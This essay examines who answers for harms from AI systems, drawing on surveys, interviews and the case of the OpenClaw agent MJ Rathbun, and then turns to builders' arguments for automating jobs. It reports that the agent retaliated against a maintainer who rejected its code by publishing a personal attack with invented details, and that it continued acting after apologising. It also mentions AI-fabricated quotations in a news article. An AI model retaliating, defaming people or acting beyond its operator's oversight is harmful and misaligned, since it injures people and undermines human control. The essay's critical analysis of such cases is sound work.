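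The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons, and each rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had a median of 4 or 5 for most. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly had medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

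One expert wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are". Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for this view. A single model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. And for the most severe harms, action by those who deploy or use the model would come too late or on too small a scale. The researcher with the optimisation procedure thought he couldn't answer for any of its applications because they were endless, but by Saeri and colleagues' reasoning, having many possible harmful uses makes a model an especially good place for a safeguard.

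The practitioners and the panel disagree less than these results suggest, because they were talking about different things. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, defines a developer as an entity that creates a model, such as a company. An engineer at that company could agree with every rating and still think the problem belonged to another department. The survey also counted makers of specialised systems separately, and the team behind a refund agent would probably be in that group.

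Another difficulty is that the experts gave a single score for responsibility, which the survey defined as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence (roughly, who should act, who can act and who contributes to the harm). A high score therefore can't resolve a dispute with an engineer who admits contributing to a harm but claims to have had no way of preventing it.

The panel may also have leaned towards people already worried about AI, since some experts nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not resolve them. For example, people can agree on what a cloud-computing company supplied and still disagree about whether it should answer for what its customers did.

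When several parties share responsibility, each can add a safeguard in case another fails. But Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing can also create an "accountability sink", in which everyone has some responsibility and nobody acts on it. They want the main responsibility to stay with developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, while others add further protection.

### When not knowing is an excuse

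Ignorance is sometimes a good excuse. Someone who wrote a widely used sorting program 20 years ago has not wronged the customers of a badly built refund agent that uses it, because nobody could have expected the programmer to foresee the agent and there was no sensible precaution to take. The excuse weakens when a harm is easier to foresee and investigate. The payment tool's maker can't know about one cracked kettle, but could easily test what happens when an agent asks to refund ten times the price of an order.

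People often know that there are gaps in their knowledge. A student in Widder and Nafus's study was building software to detect cancer from X-ray images. He didn't know how the X-ray machine had produced the images or even what it looked like. It would be harsh to blame him for honest ignorance, but he knew about the gap, which was a good reason to consult someone who used the machine before anyone relied on the software.

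The technical lead at the virtual-reality company is harder to excuse. His colleagues had the information about customers, and the company arranged for him not to hear it. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, since engineers who attend every client meeting have less time to write software. But he also seemed relieved to avoid the social side of the work. People who arrange not to learn something because it might trouble them can't fairly use their ignorance as an excuse.

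It is often hard to tell whether a company can't find something out or would rather not, but it helps to look at what it learns when it stands to make money. Another participant's company offered its software both as an open download and through a sign-up that required an email address. He preferred the sign-up because it kept the company "far more in touch with our customers". A company can use the email addresses it collects for sales to ask users what they are building.

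If a company takes on 10,000 clients without any means of checking on them, its ignorance of what they do is partly a result of its own plan. An engineer who had no say in that plan has a better excuse than the executives who approved it.

Examining a client's data is sometimes enough to change a project. Widder and Nafus describe an engineer whose team received a request for "object tracking" from a potential client. She watched the videos supplied as training data and saw garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would report them as doing nothing when they took a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. She may have been the only person on the team who examined the footage, and her colleagues could not have learned about the breaks from the label "object tracking".

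Lack of control is also a weaker excuse than it may seem, because control comes in degrees. One team in the study removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds faces in an image, into facial recognition, which identifies whose they are. A determined person could still train a recognition system, but it would take more work. *Digital complicity* mentions a related distinction by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, between enabling harm and facilitating it. In the everyday sense of those words, a builder can make a harm easier without making it possible. The builder may deserve less blame for this, but has still contributed to the harm.

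Companies sometimes defend themselves by saying their technology is general-purpose. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this puzzling, since harmless uses don't cancel out harmful ones, but they set out six factors that explain when the defence is persuasive. It seems a poor defence for the team behind an agent that handles refunds, which knows exactly what job the agent will do and roughly who will deal with it.

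Builders also say that the client has taken over responsibility. Morally, this is true only if the client knows about the problem, accepts it and can do something about it. The translation engineer assumed that the next person would understand bias. But a practitioner told Orr and Davis that accountability didn't come up with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand". If clients don't understand the problem, a builder who says nothing keeps a share of the responsibility, even if the contract assigns all the liability to the client. In the refund example, the tool maker could warn buyers that the tool will pay any amount and that they need to set a limit.

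### Three ways to repair the chain

Widder and Nafus base their proposals on "located accountability", an idea that Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and work, set out in 2002. Suchman argues that each person sees only part of a system, from a particular position, and that claiming to work outside any context is a way of avoiding responsibility. She wanted developers, who were used to thinking about separate devices, to think of building a system as "entry into the networks of working relations".

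This idea requires less of builders than many ethics checklists, which are written as if one person could know about everything from the original data to the final use. The maker of the payment tool would have to talk to some of the teams that use the tool, tell them what it doesn't check, and listen when they report problems, but would not have to predict every refund. It is less clear how far this duty extends, because the tool maker deals with product teams but has no working relationship with a customer who was refused a refund or a support worker who lost her job.

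Widder and Nafus's most modest proposal is to keep modularity and assign the ethical work more clearly. Many teams already write model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and known flaws. Each team could add what it had learned to the card as the model passed from one company to the next, and a manager could decide who was responsible for which part. Companies could adopt this easily, but it leaves little room for journalists, academics or people affected by the system. The paperwork might also remain a chore. Some teams in the study had contractors do it, and one participant didn't think model cards counted as work for customers.

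A more ambitious approach is to strengthen the links between companies. Customers could ask suppliers whether people agreed to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it earned a decent wage. Buyers of physical goods commonly ask such questions, and contracts could require answers. Companies could also tell their engineers about incidents elsewhere, so that they have more to discuss than a few famous scandals. Widder and Nafus acknowledge that these steps would make harmful uses harder but wouldn't prevent them, or guarantee that the people harmed would be heard.

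Their most radical option is to stop building general-purpose parts and make software with the people who will use it. They cite a North Carolina project in which the researcher Mary Gray worked with community health workers on a patient intake form. The project took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of biweekly ones. Working this way gives people a chance to object before the software exists, but it still depends on general-purpose programming tools made by strangers.

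For automation agents, stronger links between companies seem the most practical of the three. Product teams already talk to their clients, and they can refuse to buy a payment tool from a supplier who won't explain what it checks. They have much less influence over the large companies that train the models. Those companies may not answer even excellent questions from a two-person team, but a regulator can require them to.

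## Who answers when an agent acts on its own

A regulator can question the people behind an agent only if it can find them. In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source framework whose suppliers Nguyen and colleagues traced. The agent's operator came forward after six days but did not give a name.

### From rejected code to personal attack

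Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, explains that the project required a human to be involved in any new code, to spare the volunteers who review it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, had no human involved in its code. The first two dates below come from the reference site Longterm Wiki, and most of the rest comes from Shambaugh's posts.

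- 31 January: An account for MJ Rathbun opens on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's volunteers review code.
- 10 February: The agent proposes a change to three files, with tests that show a 36% speed-up. Shambaugh soon closes the proposal because the task is meant for human contributors.
- 11 February: Eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, the agent publishes a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".
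- 12 February: Shambaugh publishes his first account. Before the 59 hours are up, the agent also posts an apology, but the attack stays online.
- About 17 February: The operator comes forward anonymously, and Shambaugh asks them to shut the agent down.
- By 21 February: The operator has deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

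The task was a teaching exercise. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up for beginners than the change itself would have taken. The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code whoever wrote it.

In its post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and blamed his decision on ego and fear of competition. Shambaugh recounts in his first post, which Longterm Wiki has kept, that the agent had searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the attack. Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be, since he already understood such agents and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he doubts that the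 next thousand targets will be ready.

### Did the agent act alone?

Before the operator came forward, 404 Media warned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that MJ Rathbun might be a human pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh later put the chance of that at 5%. He thought it 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 75% likely that the agent had written and published it on its own.

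His evidence for the last possibility is circumstantial but fairly good. The account was active at regular intervals day and night, and it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. The operator's own statement has spelling mistakes and a different style, including differently shaped apostrophes. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and has released no logs.

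In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and their own virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The agents very rarely kept working towards a goal by themselves, and usually asked their owners what to do next. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, but even after the team had fixed its set-up, it saw agents work independently for long periods only when a person had explicitly told them to. MJ Rathbun's operator had done exactly that, telling the agent to set itself reminders for almost everything and to manage them without help. It is therefore plausible that the agent ran unsupervised for a long time, but its operator had set it up to do so.

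In all three of Shambaugh's scenarios, whoever ran the account is the person to question. That person is more to blame if they ordered the attack than if they failed to prevent it.

### What the operator, the author and the model providers controlled

The operator controlled nearly everything specific to this agent. They set up its machine and accounts, chose the models, and gave it the job of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. They also told it to blog often so they could read about its work without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

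OpenClaw adds a personality file called SOUL.md to what the model reads on every turn. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included orders such as "Don't stand down". Its only firm rules were not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

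In their statement, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went out. (One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a missing "not".) When the agent reported the backlash, they told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they then left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

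The operator also couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had entered the file. In a passage that a reader quoted on the forum Hacker News, the operator assumed the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That may be true, but keeping a dated copy of the file would have settled it.

Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, controlled the framework and its default settings. The default personality file told the agent "You're becoming someone" and invited it to rewrite the file as it learned who it was. Steinberger couldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun once it was running, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger says of the software's ability to change its own code, "I didn't even plan it so much. It just happened." But he also says he deliberately made the agent aware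 of its source code. The invitation to rewrite the personality file can't have been an accident either, because someone had to write it.

Steinberger has put responsibility mainly on users. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he argued that the danger comes with any agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages externally, and that users need to understand the authority they are granting. A hostile critic writes in flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* that Steinberger said "the cat's out of the bag" when people without technical knowledge began installing the software. If that report is fair, he knew that many users lacked the understanding he was relying on. He joined OpenAI a few days after the attack (Fortune, 2026), and OpenClaw remained open source.

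A model provider controls how it trains a model and which requests the model refuses. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when people ask through the companies' websites, so providers can prevent some of them. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't name the providers, and none is known to have commented. A provider has even less control when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

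Any of these parties might have prevented the attack. The operator could have read the post first, OpenClaw could have required approval for public posts by default, and the model could have refused to write it. Dania Durnas of the firm Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, objects that OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous. IBM's developers described the same conflict between control and capability, but it seems a weak excuse here, because an agent whose job is to fix bugs would be nearly as useful if a person had to approve its posts about named individuals.

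### Twenty conditions, and 17 in one agent

Nguyen and colleagues use the attack to illustrate a broader theory about the conditions under which nobody can be held to account. They marked each passage describing such a condition in 15 academic papers, then in 27 expert interviews from one of their earlier projects. Thirteen of the experts had a technical background, seven a legal one, and seven worked on the social side of AI. This gave the researchers a list of 20 conditions in nine categories.

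The researchers turned each condition into a question and answered all 20 for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 conditions:

| Category | Detected in OpenClaw | Passages in papers | Passages in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility is spread over many people and firms | 4 of 4 | 69 | 55 |
| The actor cannot be punished | 3 of 3 | 19 | 21 |
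| Rules are unclear, or builders don't know them | 2 of 2 | 18 | 58 |
| Nobody can explain or trace what the system did | 2 of 2 | 68 | 26 |
| The actor has no capacity for moral responsibility | 1 of 1 | 29 | 12 |
| The system acts or changes too fast for oversight | 2 of 2 | 21 | 19 |
| Blame moves to someone or something else | 3 of 4 | 41 | 33 |
| People present AI as beyond human control | 0 of 1 | 27 | 4 |
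| Profit or speed comes first | 0 of 1 | 23 | 20 |

The numbers on the right count passages, so they can't show how common a view is. The interviews contain 58 passages about rules, more than twice the number of people interviewed, because one person can bring up a subject several times. The interviewers also hadn't planned to ask about all of these conditions.

The first category covers the problem of many hands, which Nguyen and colleagues divide into four conditions. One of these conditions is new with agents. Because an agent can start other agents or rewrite its own instructions, the set of contributors keeps changing while people try to work out who did what. One AI engineer said that a fault in ordinary software might lie in line 300 of a particular file, but that with a system based on probabilities it is hard to say who is responsible.

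The conditions can also reinforce one another. If responsibility is spread over several firms, each with its own secrets, it is harder to trace what happened and easier for each firm to blame another. A machine-learning engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and thought AI developers could likewise say they were only using someone else's component.

The score of 17 out of 20 is less conclusive than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because it was so autonomous, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the score. Some answers also depend on which actor the question is about. They found that the actor lacked legal personhood and so couldn't be sued, which is true of the agent but not of its operator. Another answer assumes that OpenAI supplied the agent's reasoning without being accountable for the results, but outsiders don't know whose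 model wrote the attack. They also found no commercial pressure, even though OpenAI sponsored OpenClaw and hired its author within days of the attack.

### Standards that builders had never met

Some people who build or run AI systems don't know that professional bodies such as the ACM and the IEEE, which represent computing and engineering, publish ethical guidelines for them. Nguyen and colleagues call this "criteria disengagement". It is the one condition that turned up only in interviews, and it accounts for 20 passages. They first grouped it with gaps in regulation but separated the two when the interviews showed a different problem, since even a clear rule has no effect on a builder who has never heard of it.

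Academics who write about accountability overlooked this, perhaps because they read standards as part of their work. But the 15 papers came largely from searching one database for words beginning with "unaccountab", so other researchers may well have noticed it.

The evidence that this condition applies to OpenClaw is weak. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the project imposes no compliance requirements and that more than 26% of its community plugins have security vulnerabilities. The developers of the vulnerable plugins may never have seen a security standard, or may have known the standards and not bothered to follow them.

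Other professions make this kind of ignorance harder. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that actuaries qualify through several years of exams, and supposes that if agents began taking those exams or writing for the magazine, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. But anyone can release an agent on OpenClaw without passing an exam or joining a body that could expel them.

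Nguyen and colleagues suggest making practitioners aware of the standards, training them, and helping them apply the rules to their work. They add that writing more standards will achieve little until this happens. Criteria disengagement therefore seems to be a problem that effort can fix.

### What "regardless of effort" means

Nguyen and colleagues ask when accountability cannot be achieved "regardless of effort" in a fixed arrangement of people, software and institutions. They argue that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, much like being a company director. If an arrangement gives that status to nobody who could bear it, trying harder without changing the arrangement won't help.

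Shambaugh's experience fits this description. He appealed for the agent's owner to come forward, published the agent's activity data and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, but none of this could force the owner to give a name. If GitHub had required a verified owner for every account run by an agent, he or a court might have had someone to question within a day. Getting such a rule adopted would also take effort, by GitHub or a legislature, so "regardless of effort" refers only to effort by people who can't change the rules.

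Nguyen and colleagues come close to saying this. They place their conditions on a scale. Organisations can solve the problems at one end with existing measures, such as deciding which employee answers for a system. Most conditions lie in the middle and would need new laws or different commercial incentives, which the people who benefit from the present arrangement are likely to resist. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, where the software itself would have to answer. Even there, they say, governments can make a human liable or restrict where people use the software.

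The strict claim that accountability is impossible is therefore correct about the agent, but it matters much less than it first appears to, because hardly anyone needs MJ Rathbun itself to answer for the attack if a person can. The claim is still a useful warning against treating an agent's words as accountability. MJ Rathbun posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

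### The dog's owner

One of the 27 people Nguyen and colleagues interviewed, a professor of computer science, said, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." They use the remark to show that punishing AI makes no sense, but it also suggests that an AI's owner should answer for what it does, as a dog's owner would.

The comparison to a dog's owner works well for the matplotlib case. An owner can be at fault for letting a dog run loose even though he didn't choose for it to bite anyone. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent publish anything under its own name, encouraged it to be stubborn, and left it running after it had hurt someone. Strict liability would make Shambaugh's case even easier, because he wouldn't have to prove that the operator was at fault.

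A comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed this view on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh reproduces the comment and thinks it is confused. It is wrong, because the operator could revoke the agent's access to GitHub or switch it off, and did eventually delete its machine.

A more serious difficulty is finding the owner. People can often trace a dog to a house nearby, but MJ Rathbun had a human-sounding name, a blog and social-media accounts, and none of these led to its owner. The operator eventually explained their conduct, and Shambaugh and many others passed judgement on it. By Bovens's definition this still wasn't accountability, because the operator stayed anonymous and faced no consequences. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had considered a legal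 remedy.

That same week, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After Shambaugh pointed this out, the site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. AI had produced falsehoods about Shambaugh in both cases, but this time people knew whom to blame, and the publisher had a reputation to lose.

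Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners, and oblige platforms to enforce the rules. He is right to ask for these together, since liability does little for a victim if nobody can find the operator. But even a traceable owner may have too little money to compensate a victim. Owners of agents also depend on suppliers far more than owners of dogs do. An operator can't inspect how a provider trained its model, and may never have read the default file that invites the agent to rewrite its own personality. If the operator alone has to pay, suppliers have less reason to make their products safer. The operator might try to recover some of the money from suppliers, but OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability for everyone who contributed to the software.

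## How builders justify automating work

An agent can put people out of a job even when it works as intended, whereas liability rules deal with damage done when something goes wrong. IBM's developers rarely put job loss among their top concerns. Builders who discuss such effects give seven main reasons for going ahead: the agent takes over drudgery, it assists people rather than replacing them, new jobs will appear, users knew the risks, the law permits it, automation is inevitable, and someone else would build it anyway.

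Evidence can confirm or undermine the claims that agents remove drudgery, assist workers and create new jobs. But a builder could argue that automation is inevitable, or that someone else would build the agent anyway, even if everyone agreed that the agent was harmful.

### Drudgery, and who decides what it is

In The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that technology executives used to promise "helpful assistants that will free workers from mundane drudgery". The reporter thought most of them were lying about their plans to replace people. But when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its Economic Index (2026), just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs within ten years.

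Anthropic's engineers have already handed over some of their work to Claude. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, so dislike of the tasks doesn't explain more than half of that work.

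The engineers could also choose which tasks to give Claude. Several kept design and high-level thinking for themselves, and one was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) found a similar preference among developers elsewhere, who wanted AI to help with their core work and cut toil, but with clear limits on its role in tasks they identified with.

Workers whose employer installs an agent may not get to set such limits. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that the tasks most likely to be exposed to AI were disproportionately the ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom in how they work. It warns of "mass demoralization", which it considers a more central risk than mass unemployment. Exposure measures what AI could affect, so the finding doesn't show that employers have already taken the enjoyable tasks away,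 but it does make the drudgery claim doubtful as a general description of automation. In the shop, the refund agent might take the easy requests, including those from pleasant customers, and leave the support staff to handle disputes all day.

### Assistants that reduce the number of jobs

"It's an assistant, not an automation," said Pradeep, an AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on 57 interviews from 2021 and 2023. Two industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) likewise thought AI was meant to enhance jobs and could make them more meaningful. The same study describes a company trying to be sensitive to employees who might have spent twenty years on a task that AI was now taking over.

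Some agents only assist people. Pan and colleagues describe one that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, whose main job is to treat patients. Some of the teams in the study were building agents for short-staffed workplaces, and even agents that served outside customers typically supported human experts, who checked the results. But the most common reason practitioners in the accompanying survey gave for building their agent was to raise productivity (80%), and higher productivity can reduce the number of jobs even if the software never replaces a whole person.

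Suppose ten support workers each handle 40 requests a day, and an AI assistant raises that to 50. Eight workers could then handle the same 400 requests. The company could keep all ten if requests rose to 500, or if it let them spend longer on each customer. Whether two people lose their jobs depends on demand and on the manager, so the builder can't rule out layoffs by calling the software an assistant.

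Whether builders can describe AI as assisting people rather than displacing them depends partly on how people use the product. Anthropic found that when people used its chat products to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When they used Claude Code, its coding agent, for the same kind of output, the median session contained one human prompt. On tasks from better-paid occupations, users contributed more as Claude produced more, and Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is assisting people rather than displacing them. That is a reasonable reading of the records, but they cover only people who are still prompting the AI, so they would miss workers who no longer do these tasks because AI has replaced them.

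### New jobs, eventually

In spring 2023 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports answers from 37 early signatories, 21 of them interviewed. Almost none had seriously expected a pause. Many were academics, and all were worried enough to sign, so their answers are weak evidence of what builders in general think. Yet even they used some of the builders' arguments.

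Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, predicted the largest change to jobs in human history but thought "all sorts of new niches will open up". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, doubted that society would carefully retrain the newly unemployed to fill them. Alessandro Perilli, who had worked on the widely used automation product Ansible, said he had never before felt that technology was a serious threat to jobs, but that this time the threat seemed "so tangible and so real".

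Optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on jobs often reach compatible conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about employment and found that 37% were incompatible, against 82% for conclusions about human extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will adapt without government help. They also differ on values, including how much disruption is acceptable for a transition that benefits people on average.

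Automation can benefit people on average while some workers wait years for a new job. If a support worker loses her job in January and a suitable new kind of job appears three years later in another city, the prediction of new jobs was correct, but she has lost three years' wages.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey, one in ten respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. That is slightly below the usual rate of job loss in the United States, although Anthropic notes that its respondents tend to have stable jobs and might normally expect a lower rate. Among those who expected to lose their job, 38% blamed AI. These expectations come from frequent users of one company's product, and they can't show how many jobs have been lost or how many new ones have replaced them. They give little support to builders who claim that nobody has anything to worry about or that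 mass unemployment has arrived.

### Warnings, laws and markets

Builders who say that users knew the risks are usually talking about harms such as leaks and mistakes. An independent developer in China, for example, told users that administrators could read their chats. Marco, a senior AI-policy specialist in the study by Anthis and colleagues, took a similar approach when he told the people he advised that their aims conflicted and that they would have to choose. He added, "We will not be holding either choice against you."

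A warning is a good defence when the person who receives it bears the risk and is free to refuse it. The shop's managers may read and accept every warning about the refund agent, but nobody has asked the support workers, whose jobs are at risk, whether they accept that risk.

Davood, another interviewee, saw no conflict between ethics and profit, because he thought nobody would use a model they couldn't trust. His reasoning makes sense for agents that cheat or endanger their customers, though customers have to find out first. The market gives much weaker protection to someone who loses a job to an agent that customers like.

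Builders have a more serious defence when they follow the law and leave decisions about unemployment to elected legislators, who have a mandate that engineers lack to weigh the interests of workers, customers and firms. This may be partly why the practitioners interviewed by Roberts and Zarrin often reasoned from the law.

But the defence assumes that legislators have considered the matter. Rebecca, whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2023, was "very disappointed with the regulators" because the rules lagged behind the technology. Phillip Isola, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people believe "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". If rules on AI come about that way, the absence of a rule is very weak evidence that a product is acceptable. One participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* suggested taxing models that displace many jobs, and the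 lack of such a tax is no argument against the reason for having one.

Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive who didn't sign the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec about a related defence. "We used to argue that tech is neutral," he said. "That was my excuse." In 2015 Microsoft had published one of the first open-source facial-recognition systems, and his team had not imagined government agencies using it to harm citizens. Kuo's admission is more credible than most justifications that builders give while a product is still on sale, because he had little to gain by calling his own reasoning an excuse, though hindsight may have made him harder on himself.

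### What builders say about their own jobs

Builders tend to discuss other people's jobs in terms of tasks, efficiency and the labour market, but when they discuss their own jobs, they talk about pride, boredom, friendship and fear of becoming useless.

For *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 software practitioners. The practitioners generally saw AI tools as assistants that made them more efficient, and didn't expect to lose their jobs to AI. Their confidence rested largely on the tools' limitations, especially with complex or unfamiliar tasks, so they would need to reassess it with each new model.

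The Anthropic engineers were less sure a year later. They reported using Claude for about 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result, though more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. One engineer who had programmed for 25 years called the change "the end of an era for me". A second was optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Another described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others were delighted, and some discovered that they had never much liked writing code, only having the finished program.

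The engineers also worried about their junior colleagues. One feared for junior developers but was still optimistic about the profession. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked them fewer questions, but admitted that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. Experienced engineers can recognise a bad answer from Claude because they learned to program without it, and several wondered how newcomers would learn to do the same.

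Anthropic acknowledges that these answers were not anonymous and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Half the respondents came through internal message channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. Staff had reasons to praise their employer's product, so their remarks about losing their jobs are probably more reliable than their estimates of how productive it made them.

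By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, has clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that know it well. So builders' own jobs may be among the first that agents can do. But the OpenAI ratio doesn't measure job losses, because agents can also do work that people would otherwise have left undone. In the 2025 survey, the engineers estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would never have happened without it.

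AI researchers have put job losses fairly low on their list of worries. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it comes up in 17 transcripts, but people losing their jobs or their relevance comes up in only six. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers and said, "You become irrelevant." The interviews were about AI that improves itself, which may explain why unemployment came up so seldom. Field, Douglas and Krueger had also invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the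 larger dangers.

People who don't build AI also tend to see other people's jobs as more fragile than their own. Respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey, about 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematical occupations, were on average more worried about others losing their jobs than about losing their own. They worried most about junior colleagues. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. People can't all be safer than their peers, though frequent users of AI may be safer than colleagues who avoid it. The respondents who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were also the most hopeful about their own pay and prospects. A builder whose skills are rising in value could easily come to believe that automation benefits everyone as much.

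An engineer who is willing to automate her own job isn't asking others to take a risk she refuses to take. That counts in her favour, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people whose work her agent takes over. She can see the change coming, has some say in it, and probably has better prospects of finding other work than a support worker at a client's call centre.

### "The future of AI is already written"

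Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, wants to help bring about "the full automation of the economy". Its launch announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *You Better Mechanize*, describes a plan to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for this purpose. Agents can use the simulated workplaces to practise what people do in an office, such as finishing long tasks with no clear measure of success, working with others and coping with interruptions. Fortune reports that the company's website put the total earnings of the world's workers at about $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders, had previously helped start Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI's progress. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor.

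In October 2025 the founders published their defence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they become possible in a fairly fixed order.
2. Once an invention is possible, someone soon makes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.
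3. Separate societies arrive at the same solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, taxes and professional armies.
4. Societies can give up a technology when a good substitute exists, as with nuclear power. They can't give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons.
5. Agents that replace workers will outcompete tools that help them, because a tool still needs a person. A better vacuum cleaner speeds up one cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no cleaner at all.
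6. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.
7. It is also desirable, because it will bring abundance and medical cures.

The examples of simultaneous invention are good evidence for part of this. If Bell had given up on the telephone, the world would have had Gray's. But the examples include only inventions that someone made, because ideas that nobody pursued left no patents to count. They are also little evidence of what happens after an invention, such as who could afford a telephone, how governments regulated it or what happened to telegraph operators. What happens to support workers depends on decisions made at that later stage.

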